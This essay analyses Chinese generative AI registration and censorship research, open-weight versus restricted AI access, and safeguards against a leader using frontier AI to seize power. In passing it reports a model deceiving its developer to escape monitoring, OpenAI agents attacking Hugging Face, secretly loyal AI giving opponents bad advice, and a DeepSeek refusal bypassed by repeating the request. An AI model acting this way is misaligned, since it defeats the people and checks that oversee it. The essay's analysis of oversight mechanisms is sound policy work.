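By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Registered Generative AI Services* (2026). Another 955 applications that run on registered models had completed a simpler local registration. Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025) reports 64 registered services at the end of 2023 and 302 a year later. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) cautions that the total is not a count of models or companies. The total also doesn't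 show how many applicants the regulator turned away.

Many products still seem to break the rules. In July the law firm Merits & Tree (2026) reported that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal information. The number of products dealt with is more than six times the number of registered services and applications combined, though some may not have needed to register.

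### How Chinese models answer political questions

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model refused to answer 36 percent of them and Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3 percent.

This comparison alone cannot show that the regulations caused the refusals. Chinese models are also trained on text from a censored internet, and might avoid a subject because their training data contains little about it. Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models still refused more often in English, where uncensored text is plentiful. That makes deliberate training or filtering a more likely explanation, but doesn't show whether a company acted on an official order or on its own guess about what officials wanted.

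Liu and colleagues found that models refused a request more often when its target was China. Nothing else in the request changed, so the extra refusals must come from the target. The researchers also found that counting refusals misses much of the censorship in Chinese, because models often sent the user to official channels or gave a heavily qualified reply instead of refusing. Such deflections made up 23 percent of answers to political questions in Chinese and 2 percent in English.

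A 2013 study of Chinese social media by Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts found that censors left much criticism of the government online but removed posts that could bring people together to act. This suggests that censors might care most about preventing collective action. Liu and colleagues asked four Chinese models to label requests by their potential for collective action. The three that did so labelled low-risk political criticism as non-mobilizing 95 percent of the time. Yet refusals in the study were not limited to requests about organizing. The models could evidently tell a complaint from a call to protest, so confusion is a poor explanation for their refusing both, though their labels don't prove how they decide what to refuse.

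*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) made a broader comparison, asking models from several countries about political figures in different languages, and found a less consistent pattern. Models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. But DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often in Arabic, and the American models Claude and GPT refused more in Chinese. Some refusals occurred only because the model didn't recognise the name, so a high refusal rate is weak evidence of political intent unless researchers also vary the target, as Liu and colleagues did.

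*Wired* reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek censored its model both through training and through a filter in its own app. People who ran the published model on other computers avoided the filter, but the training still influenced its answers.

None of these studies measures whether censored answers change what people believe. The best evidence comes from an experiment that began before chatbots were common, in which Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students in Beijing free tools to get around internet censorship. Access alone had almost no effect, because most students didn't look for blocked news. When the researchers also encouraged students to read foreign news for a few months, those students kept reading it and came to trust the government less. A chatbot that never raises a forbidden subject may therefore censor quite effectively, since many users would not think to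 look for the subject elsewhere. This is only an inference, because the experiment studied students' use of websites and did not test chatbots.

### Facial recognition and unrest

There is stronger evidence that an AI tool has helped the Chinese authorities prevent protest, but that tool is facial recognition, not generative AI. *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, combined news records of 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 with almost 3 million government contracts. Local authorities bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their area. The economists compared each area with itself over time, so permanent differences between rich and poor areas cannot explain this result.

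Showing that the cameras then reduced unrest is harder, because officials buy them where they expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people gather outdoors but is beyond officials' control. As a hypothetical example, if good protest weather added ten incidents in areas with few AI cameras and six in areas with many, the difference of four would be an estimate of what the cameras prevented. The study found that weather favourable to protest produced less unrest in areas that had already invested heavily in the technology.

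Camera purchases, unlike the weather, are not close to random. An area that bought many cameras may also have recruited informers or found other ways to deter protest, and the cameras' estimated effect would then include the effect of those measures. The data on unrest also come from news reports, so better local censorship could look like fewer protests. I consider the link from unrest to purchases well established and the link from purchases to less unrest probable.

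In the study, companies that won these police contracts went on to produce about 49 percent more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers. If that is right, repression and innovation can support each other, and a government need not choose between controlling its citizens and having a strong AI industry. The finding can't simply be extended to chatbots, because camera companies earn money from police contracts, whereas political censorship is mostly a cost to chatbot companies.

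### Regime protection, consumer protection or industrial policy

On one reading, the rules' main purpose is to protect the regime. Article 4 and the standard's list of risks both begin with socialist values, and whether a service needs an assessment depends on its power to influence public opinion. On this view, the consumer protections are useful but secondary, and they make the political controls easier to defend.

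The consumer protections can also be read as sincere. The rules on virtual partners for children address a danger that worries parents outside China too. Courts have also enforced some of the ordinary duties. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held an AI company liable for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, without permission, relying partly on the Interim Measures. Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of the rules on human-like AI with laws in New York and California. She thinks the American laws mostly leave adults to judge the risks for themselves and intervene in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China's approach treats users as vulnerable and builds social values into the product. Her account explains why many Chinese parents might welcome the rules, but she doesn't address who decides which values to build in.

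Scholars who study how the rules were made describe a process of bargaining. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has traced how academics, companies and competing ministries influenced the rules. For example, the technology company Tencent promoted the neutral term "deep synthesis" in place of "deepfake", and regulators adopted it. Companies including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the 2025 standard, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

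The government also softened the Interim Measures after publishing a draft in April 2023. The Decoder's *China demands public generative AI conform to core values of socialism* reports that the final version covered only services for the public, asked companies for "effective measures" instead of guaranteed results, and dropped a threatened fine of up to 100,000 yuan. Local governments want AI companies to succeed too. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* presents the city's registrations as an economic achievement.

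Cases in which the aims conflict can test these readings. The Measures call for accurate answers but also forbid content that harms the nation's image. A truthful account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square would meet the first requirement and violate the second, and DeepSeek's chatbot declined to discuss the killings when journalists asked in January 2025. When industrial policy conflicted with strict procedures in 2023, industry won real concessions, but these mostly affected who had to comply and how severely officials would punish failure. The ban on inciting subversion remained. The evidence fits a government that sincerely pursues several aims but will compromise on the others before it risks its own survival.

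### What a democracy could copy

Many of the requirements would work under any government. Han Kun compares China's duty to tell users they are talking to a machine with a similar duty in the European Union's AI Act. American law requires online services to report child abuse images they find. Tests before release, lists of questions a model must refuse and regular updates are ordinary tools for preventing misuse, and they are political only because of what they cover.

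Democracies have also tried to influence what models output about politics. In February 2024 an Indian minister publicly said that Google's Gemini had broken the law with its answer to a question about whether Narendra Modi was a fascist. In March India's government told large platforms to get permission before releasing AI models still under test. It dropped the requirement two weeks later, after start-ups and investors complained. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. The order doesn't apply to models the public uses, but a company that wants government contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everybody.

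Other features are much harder to reproduce without one-party rule. Germany bans Holocaust denial, but its governing parties cannot make it a crime to call for their removal from office. A German company can challenge a ban in a court that the government doesn't control, and newspapers can report on the case. In China, the Party defines the forbidden content, a Party office supervises the filings, and the courts answer to the Party. A company may negotiate over deadlines and technical tests, but it has no independent court in which to argue that a chatbot should be free to criticize Xi Jinping.

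An elected leader who had already weakened the courts and the press would face fewer of these obstacles. If the country had a registration system like China's, he could add questions about himself to those that models must refuse, and companies would have to pass the new test to stay in business.

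## Wider access to AI as protection against the state

A registration system like China's works because most people use AI through companies that officials can regulate. Officials have much less control over someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer. This is one reason some people think spreading AI widely would protect the public from the state.

Forethought reasons that if everyone had AI that could help with seizing power, a small group would struggle to take over a country because others could keep it in check. On this view, no executive can gain exclusive access as long as courts, legislators, journalists, local governments and rival firms have comparable AI. The argument does not address the danger of singular loyalty, and it assumes that the others' AI is in fact comparable and that comparable AI gives them comparable power.

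Supporters of wider access often merge four policies that give people quite different things.

| Policy | What people outside the executive get | Who could take it away |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A model they can run and alter themselves | Nobody, though a government could stop later releases |
| Several competing developers | A choice of suppliers | A government that merges, bans or pressures the developers |
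| Guaranteed access for courts, legislators and auditors | The best models, including some too dangerous to publish | Whoever can repeal the guarantee or cut off the service |
| Defensive tools for the public | Protection against particular attacks, such as hacking or a new virus | Hardly anyone, once people own the tools |

In an August letter, Microsoft (2026) and other technology companies argued that open models, whose weights are published, would widen access to AI, encourage competition and give Americans more control over technology they rely on. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* points out that most of the letter's backers have business interests in open models. It also relays a report that Anthropic and OpenAI have privately lobbied to restrict Chinese open models, although OpenAI signed the letter. Konwinski (2026) makes a more political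 case in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, arguing that distrust of concentrated power is part of both open science and democracy.

Forethought recommends guaranteed access to AI and several suppliers. The best-known advocate of defensive tools is Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. He calls his approach *d/acc*, for decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. It means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, without giving central authorities more power.

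In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) also criticizes people who want decentralized AI but neglect defence. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in charge permanently. His approach therefore does not support publishing every model.

### How far open models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one index. On this index, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. To measure the lag on each day, Epoch found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. This method favours open models because it counts them as level if they come out ahead in as few as 5 percent of resampled versions of the data. If an open model has to score higher outright,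 the lag is six months.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking ability of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models from four months earlier on short tasks and one from nearly seven months earlier on a simulated attack against a company network. AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber, but Epoch used different tests, so the gap may not have widened again.

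The true gap is probably larger. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more closely to public ones. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch also cannot score models that companies have not released, and a president might demand those models.

If a president gets a new model three months before its release, and open models trail released ones by six months, opponents who rely on open models are nine months behind him. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of the hacking tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the president's AI could handle tasks about three times as long as his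 opponents' AI could (2^(9/5.7)). If AI began to automate AI research and the doubling time fell to one month, his AI could handle tasks 512 times as long.

A small newspaper may be further behind, because the best open models need expensive hardware. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

### The same model with 1,000 times the compute

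Suppose that a citizens' group and a state run the same open model, but the state has 1,000 times the compute. AISI estimates that one long attempt at its simulated network attack costs about $46 with GLM-5.2. For a task of similar size, the group could buy 10 attempts for $460, and the state could buy 10,000 for $460,000. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

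1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Group, 10 attempts | State, 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | Almost 100% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% | 10% |

Sharing the model therefore nearly equalizes power on easy tasks, such as summarizing a budget, but the state wins almost every time on hard ones, such as finding a new way into a well-defended phone. The formula somewhat exaggerates the state's advantage, because copies of one model tend to fail in the same way.

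Extra compute can also improve a single attempt. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete 10.5-hour hacking tasks, up from 3.1 hours, when researchers let it process five times as much text. But the gains have limits. In AISI's 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 typically stalled after about 11 steps, even with a very large amount of compute.

In some contests the weaker side needs only one success. If 20 of a government's 20,000 published contracts are corrupt and the group can afford to check 2,000 at random, it has about an 88 percent chance of finding at least one corrupt contract (1 − 0.9^20). The state could check all 20,000, but this would not help it hide a contract that newspapers had already printed.

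The group can still read only what the government has published. A parliamentary committee with the same model could demand two million internal emails and use it to read them over a weekend. If the emails revealed a crime, a prosecutor could bring charges and a judge could order the police to act. The group's AI gives it none of these powers. Better AI therefore adds most to what institutions with legal authority can do, which is a good reason to give them access first.

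### Restricted releases

Some companies already withhold dangerous capabilities from the public. Anthropic strictly limited the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because it was so good at finding software flaws, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. In September, OpenAI said that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, Axios reported.

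Limiting access to a powerful hacking tool keeps it from criminals while defenders repair their systems, but also from an opposition party that wants to check its own phones for weaknesses. If intelligence officers are among the people with access, the state can find flaws in those phones that the party cannot.

The danger grows when the government chooses who gets access. SAN's *The US has classified code as weapons before* (2026) cites a report that the government was "approving access customer by customer" during the preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. There is no evidence that officials used this power to exclude critics, but it would let them refuse a newspaper's security team without explanation.

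Forethought proposes sharing AI capabilities less widely the more dangerous they are. Several government bodies would oversee AI that designs weapons, and the people who secure critical systems would get hacking tools first. AI that gives strategic advice would normally be available to the public. If it proved too disruptive, access would still go to representatives of every political party, auditors and foreign governments.

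A made-up example shows why a small group of outsiders can be enough. Suppose 10 independent bodies have the same restricted model as a president, and each has a 30 percent chance of noticing misuse by him and stopping it in time. The chance that none does is 0.7^10, or about 3 percent. If each body also has a 0.1 percent chance per year of letting the model leak, the risk of a leak is about 1 percent per year. With 10,000 bodies, a leak would be almost certain, while the chance that nobody stopped the president could fall by only 3 percentage points. This result depends on the 10 bodies actually being independent of him.

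### Published weights

Once a developer has published a model's weights, no government can recall them, which benefits both dissidents and terrorists. AISI points out that the developer also permanently loses the ability to monitor users, improve safeguards or withdraw the model.

The safeguards on current open models are weak. CAISI, the US government's civilian testing centre, found that GLM-5.2 would help develop software attacks and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI got past the refusal by repeating the request a few times. A repressive government can also use published weights. Its police could install a model to sort intercepted messages even if every AI company refused to serve them.

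Supporters reply that defenders benefit as well. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the article objects that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, while a hospital cannot. Delangue's argument is fairly good for software, which companies can repair remotely, but it is weaker for biology, as is the wider case for resilience.

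Publishing dangerous models could also provoke the surveillance it is supposed to prevent. If officials cannot stop misuse through the developer, they may want to monitor data centres, downloads or private computers. This has not happened in the United States so far, but one serious attack with an open model could change that quickly. The White House told companies in August that its voluntary safety tests would not cover open-weight models, though The Decoder relays a report that it was considering bans on particular Chinese ones.

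Open models can't be withdrawn once released, but they do become outdated. If the length of hacking tasks that frontier AI can handle keeps doubling at its current rate, it would grow more than 18-fold during two years without a new open release. *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* notes that Chinese developers supply nearly all up-to-date open language models, and cites a report that China's commerce ministry has discussed limits on the most advanced ones. Webster (2026) observes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping praised openness in July but also called for AI to be secure and controllable. An American opposition party that relied on open models to resist the president would therefore depend on the Chinese government to keep allowing new ones.

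In the US, free-speech law might protect the publication of AI model weights. In the 1990s, a student named Daniel Bernstein sued the US government because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program, and a federal judge ruled that computer code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that opinion for a rehearing that never finished. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but thinks any licensing system should include free-speech protections.

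Publishing model weights is worthwhile because it gives citizens a minimum level of access to AI that no leader can take away. It suits general-purpose models whose risks defenders have had several months to prepare for. It does not give citizens AI equal to the state's, and it is not justified for any model that would seriously help someone make a pathogen.

### Several competing developers

Competition protects the public better against a company's chief executive than against a president, because a president can give every company in the country the same order. Dawn's *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge* reports that the June 2026 order that led Anthropic to withdraw two models and the vetting of GPT-5.6's customers came in quick succession. Having two American suppliers did not help customers who wanted frontier AI without the government's permission.

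Foreign and open models gave users another option. Dawn reports that the combined share of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, fell from 55 to 33 percent between January and June. Most of that period came before the restrictions, so lower prices probably explain more of the change than fear of the government.

Rising costs also threaten competition. *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts today's AI, which keeps moving into larger data centres, with the computers of the 1970s, which became smaller and more widely distributed. Competition is still worth protecting for the same reasons that a single national project is a bad idea. However, it will restrain a president only if some developers are outside his reach.

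### Guaranteed access for courts and legislators

Guaranteed access does the most to prevent a power grab because it strengthens the institutions that can lawfully stop one. It also gives dangerous capabilities to far fewer people than publishing model weights does.

A guarantee of access could still fail in practice. If a legislature used the executive's computers, officials could read the legislature's questions and learn which abuses it was investigating. They could also slow the service down during a dispute. Forethought says that a secretly loyal AI could also give deliberately bad advice to opponents of the person it serves. A legislature or court would therefore need a model that the executive neither runs nor supplies, and preferably a second model to check the first one's answers.

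The guarantee would also have to include the minority party. If only the legislature's leaders had access, a president whose party controlled the chamber would face no additional scrutiny. For this reason, Forethought wants several people from every major party to receive information about frontier AI. But a leader with a large enough majority could repeal the law, so guaranteed access offers the most protection before a takeover begins.

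### Defensive tools for the public

Defensive tools carry the least risk of the four policies. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #27* summarizes an earlier essay in which Buterin proposed them as an alternative to giving governments control of AI to protect the public. In his later essay, he imagines people in 2042 stopping a pandemic with air filters, pocket virus testers and masks, without compulsory lockdowns. People share data from their testers using cryptography that hides their identities.

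Air filters protect people from the state indirectly, by giving officials less reason to claim emergency powers or watch everyone, but they do nothing to stop an unlawful arrest. Secure phones and encrypted messages help more directly because they make it harder to spy on opponents.

Defensive tools take time to reach people, and attackers can use that time. In October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Each attack cost about $1,000. Attackers can therefore use a published fix to find the flaw, so defenders also need faster ways to install updates.

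Buterin would encourage better defences by making people liable for harm if an AI hijacks their equipment. If that proved too weak, he would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that let it run only with new signatures each week from three international bodies. The signatures would authorise every machine or none, so a president could not use them to switch off a newspaper's AI and keep his own running. However, Buterin expects governments to exempt their armed forces from AI safety rules. If the bodies withheld their signatures and military hardware kept running, the state's advantage over its citizens would grow.

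## Conditions for giving a government control of frontier AI

Wider access to AI can help citizens and courts resist a government, but it cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model. For that, a government needs some power over the company. Six questions help to decide whether it should have a particular power:

1. What power moves?
2. Which office receives it?
3. Who can veto its use?
4. Who can see its use?
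5. Can anyone withdraw it?
6. What risk of misuse or accident does it remove?

The answer about risk shows what the public gains from a power, and the other answers show how much that power would help a leader who wanted to take over. Even a large power may be acceptable if people whom the leader cannot dismiss can see and block its use. Giving even a good government a small power is not worthwhile if that power removes no real risk.

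| | Incident reporting | Licensing with audits | Evaluators inside companies | Single national project | International project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power that moves** | Early knowledge of failures | Authority to keep a model off the market | None to the state | Control of staff, weights and compute | The same, shared among members |
| **Who receives it** | An agency and a prosecutor | A regulator | Outside experts, whom the company chooses | The president and a director | A body in which one country may hold most votes |
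| **Who can veto its use** | Nobody, but a report compels little | A court | The company, by limiting access | A board, if the president cannot dismiss it | Members with over a third of the votes, on major decisions |
| **Who can see its use** | Mostly the agency | Auditors, and the public in part | Evaluators, and the public in part | Officials with clearance | Member governments |
| **Can anyone withdraw it** | Yes, by repeal | Yes, by repeal | Yes, at the company's wish | Hardly, once rivals have gone | With difficulty |
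| **Risk it removes** | Repeated accidents | Release of dangerous models | Dangers that arise before release | Racing at home, some theft | Racing among members, dominance by one country |

### Incident reports and audits

Illinois enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third state law to impose safety and reporting duties on large AI developers, after California's and New York's, and the first to require annual independent audits. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audits begin a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

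The Illinois Senate's version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Neither office can use a report to shut a model down or read users' conversations. A governor who wanted to abuse the system would learn little beyond early news of accidents, so incident reporting passes the test easily.

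One weakness of the reporting rules is that the two offices can choose whether to pass reports to the legislature, and the public gets only a yearly summary without names. Another is the narrow definition of an incident. It includes, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has reported any injuries from the July attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under these rules.

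The bill also covers only nongovernmental developers, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government". A federal project that trained its own models would therefore not have to report to Illinois. Illinois probably could not change this, because the US Constitution generally prevents states from regulating federal operations. Congress would have to require such reports.

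The audits have a similar limit, because the developer writes the safety framework that the auditor checks. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audits with earlier laws that rely on documents the developers write. Under the senate's version, the auditor sees unredacted material, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The auditor can catch violations of the framework, but a company with a weak one may still pass.

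Illinois requires large AI developers to file a yearly disclosure statement but does not license their models. In the senate's version, the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The European Commission has had stronger powers since August 2026, when it became able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask the provider to restrict or withdraw it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

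The power to withdraw a model could help a leader silence critics who rely on it. In the EU, this power belongs to an office with no army or police force, and companies can challenge the Commission's decisions in its courts. A president with the same power would be more dangerous because he could combine it with his other powers. However, the AI Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes. Both laws therefore miss most of the government uses that would matter in a coup.

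### Evaluators inside companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested a model only when it was finished. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Such tests also miss how companies use models internally before release. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

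In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements give them less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

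Independent reviews arranged by AI companies give the state no new power, so they would not help a leader seize control. Their weakness is that the companies control them. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that the evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and what they published, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact only confidential information.

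Evaluators can also have financial ties to the developers they evaluate. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and the two companies also run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out. The Illinois bill bars developers and auditors from having a financial interest in each other, which might rule out a firm with ties like these.

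A legislature could require every AI company to accept embedded evaluators, and could let them publish without the company's approval. It would also have to decide who chooses them. If the president chose them, he would have his own people inside every company, with access to its most sensitive work. It would be safer for a body outside the executive to approve a pool of evaluators and assign them to companies at random.

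The evaluators' instructions also matter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) deals with models that covertly subvert their developers. An evaluator who looks only for this danger could miss a loyalty that a chief executive had deliberately built into a model. Forethought would help auditors find such a loyalty by giving them access to the model's internal workings and training data, and ideally to the training code and a record of every change to it. Evaluators should also examine any special version of a model that a company supplies to a government.

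### A single national project

Special versions would hardly matter if the government owned the only project. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make such a project safer, without recommending one. Congress would create a civilian-led board of technical experts, and the project would need the board's approval to train a model at a new scale or to use one for new kinds of research. Before each major step, the technical team would have to present evidence that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people.

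These rules would do much more to prevent accidents than to prevent abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes the concentration of power from her study, and her board would judge technical safety but not what the government does with a safe model. If a president wanted to use a reliable model to search his opponents' tax records, the board would have no grounds to object. Her plan for responding to an "internal coup" by people inside the project includes military intervention, which would be little use if the commander-in-chief were one of the plotters.

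One of her models for appointing the board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may come from one party. These rules keep a president from filling the board with allies, but they don't stop him from dismissing members who resist him.

Her plan for an internal auditor, a special inspector general with expertise in AI, has the same weakness. In January 2025, Donald Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law requires. Eight months later, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors. Congress would do better to use its own Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and does not answer to the president.

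Forethought would also let several organisations sell access to the systems a central project trains. These sellers could not replace the rival developers the project had absorbed, but they would give more people outside the government access to its models. Unless such measures are in law from the start, a single national project fails the test, because one office would gain nearly every power over frontier AI and no outsider could reliably stop it.

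### Sharing a project among countries

In Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a way to share this power. His model is Intelsat, which countries founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the AI project with four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them.

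The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Votes would depend on shares, and the United States would hold 52 percent, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model and which loyalties to forbid, would need two-thirds of the votes. The other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them, so the United States would need all of them, or some of the later members, to win a major vote.

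However, the draft treaty could let the United States take major decisions alone, because shares bought by companies carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23 percent on sale to later members, only 77 percent of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of these, or 67.5 percent. MacAskill's summary avoids this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. The draft treaty omits this requirement, although it may be the most important check in the design.

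The founders would also share physical control. Each would hold part of the encrypted model weights. MacAskill suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir invented, which can split the secret key that unlocks them. The designers hide the key, *s*, in a formula such as

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²,

where *a*₁ and *a*₂ are random numbers. They give the countries the values of *f*(1), *f*(2), *f*(3) and so on. Any three countries can work out *s*, while two learn nothing about it. Adding more terms to the formula raises the number of countries that must cooperate.

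Splitting the key protects a stored model better than a running one, because computers normally have to unlock the weights to use them. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, where the government might seize an unlocked copy. MacAskill would therefore give every founding country access to kill switches for the data centres. He doubts that the United States would accept this and mentions a weaker version, in which each country could destroy only its own chips. Under that version, a US government that broke the treaty would keep its chips.

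MacAskill thinks a coalition of democracies would be less likely than a single country to become authoritarian, because each member would fear the others and insist on checks. This is a good argument that a coalition would keep one country from dominating the rest, but a weaker argument that it would prevent abuse at home, since foreign governments might tolerate a president who kept his promises to them but used AI against his own opponents.

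The project would also have a monopoly on AGI, at least for a time, so like a single national project, it would have no rivals. MacAskill is only tentatively in favour, and has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI systems do what people intend.

His treaty would be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came sooner. Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent, because the United States began with a majority of the votes and gave it up under the permanent agreements of the early 1970s. But a member might use control of AGI to resist such a change, which it could not do with a satellite network.

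### Safeguards and how they could fail

Whichever arrangement a country chooses, its army should not depend on a single source of AI. Forethought adds that the army's suppliers need to use AI from different developers, a condition that a buyer could easily overlook. If three drone makers all use the same AI model to design their software, a secret loyalty in that model could end up in the software of all three. Suppliers may abandon this rule when one model is clearly the best.

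Forethought describes two ways to stop one person from commanding enough military AI for a coup. Junior officers could each control a small group of machines, so that a general would still need their cooperation. This protection disappears if the army later replaces the officers with software. Alternatively, orders to large groups of machines could require approval from several people, and a court might be able to veto them. Commanders would want an exception for emergencies, and approval would provide little protection if the president had appointed everyone who gave it. The limits should also cover civilian robots that someone could quickly turn into weapons.

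Publishing the rules for government AI models would let outsiders challenge a bad rule before an agency relied on it. One of Forethought's rules is that government AI must serve the official purpose of its institution and not a party or politician. But no set of rules covers every case, and every way of filling the gaps has risks:

- If a model follows what the authors of the rules intended, they gain power through intentions that nobody else can find in the text.
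- If it obeys a committee, the committee could order a coup. Soldiers would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed to be the government, but an obedient model would not.
- If it interprets the text for itself, somebody may find a loophole.

Forethought has no complete solution. It recommends a very large effort to test the rules in advance, including on absurd and controversial cases.

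An agency could also publish one set of rules and run a model that follows another. To detect this, auditors can calculate a *hash* of the weights of the model they tested and check whether the model in use has the same one. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights. A match shows only that the agency is running the tested model, so auditors still have to rely on their original tests to judge whether that model follows the published rules.

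A hash can protect **logs** as well. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, nobody can remove or change an old entry without creating a mismatch in the hashes. The system could send the latest hash to a court and the legislature every hour, along with encrypted copies of the entries. The executive could then destroy its own records but not the copies. It might still run a second model without logs, so inspectors would have to compare the recorded work with the computing power the agency used.

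Courts and legislators need their own access to advanced AI to make sense of millions of log entries. If a model is too dangerous to share with them, Forethought suggests at least letting several trusted groups monitor its use. A president could try to block this oversight by classifying the logs, so the law should specify in advance which judges and legislators may read them.

**Whistleblowers** can reveal what the logs don't record. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that nobody has tested whether US law protects federal employees who use official channels for dissent. Contractors can get protection for reporting "a substantial and specific danger", but AI risks are often too uncertain to meet that standard. She favours a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. She would also let a representative argue an anonymous employee's case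 before a panel required to resolve it.

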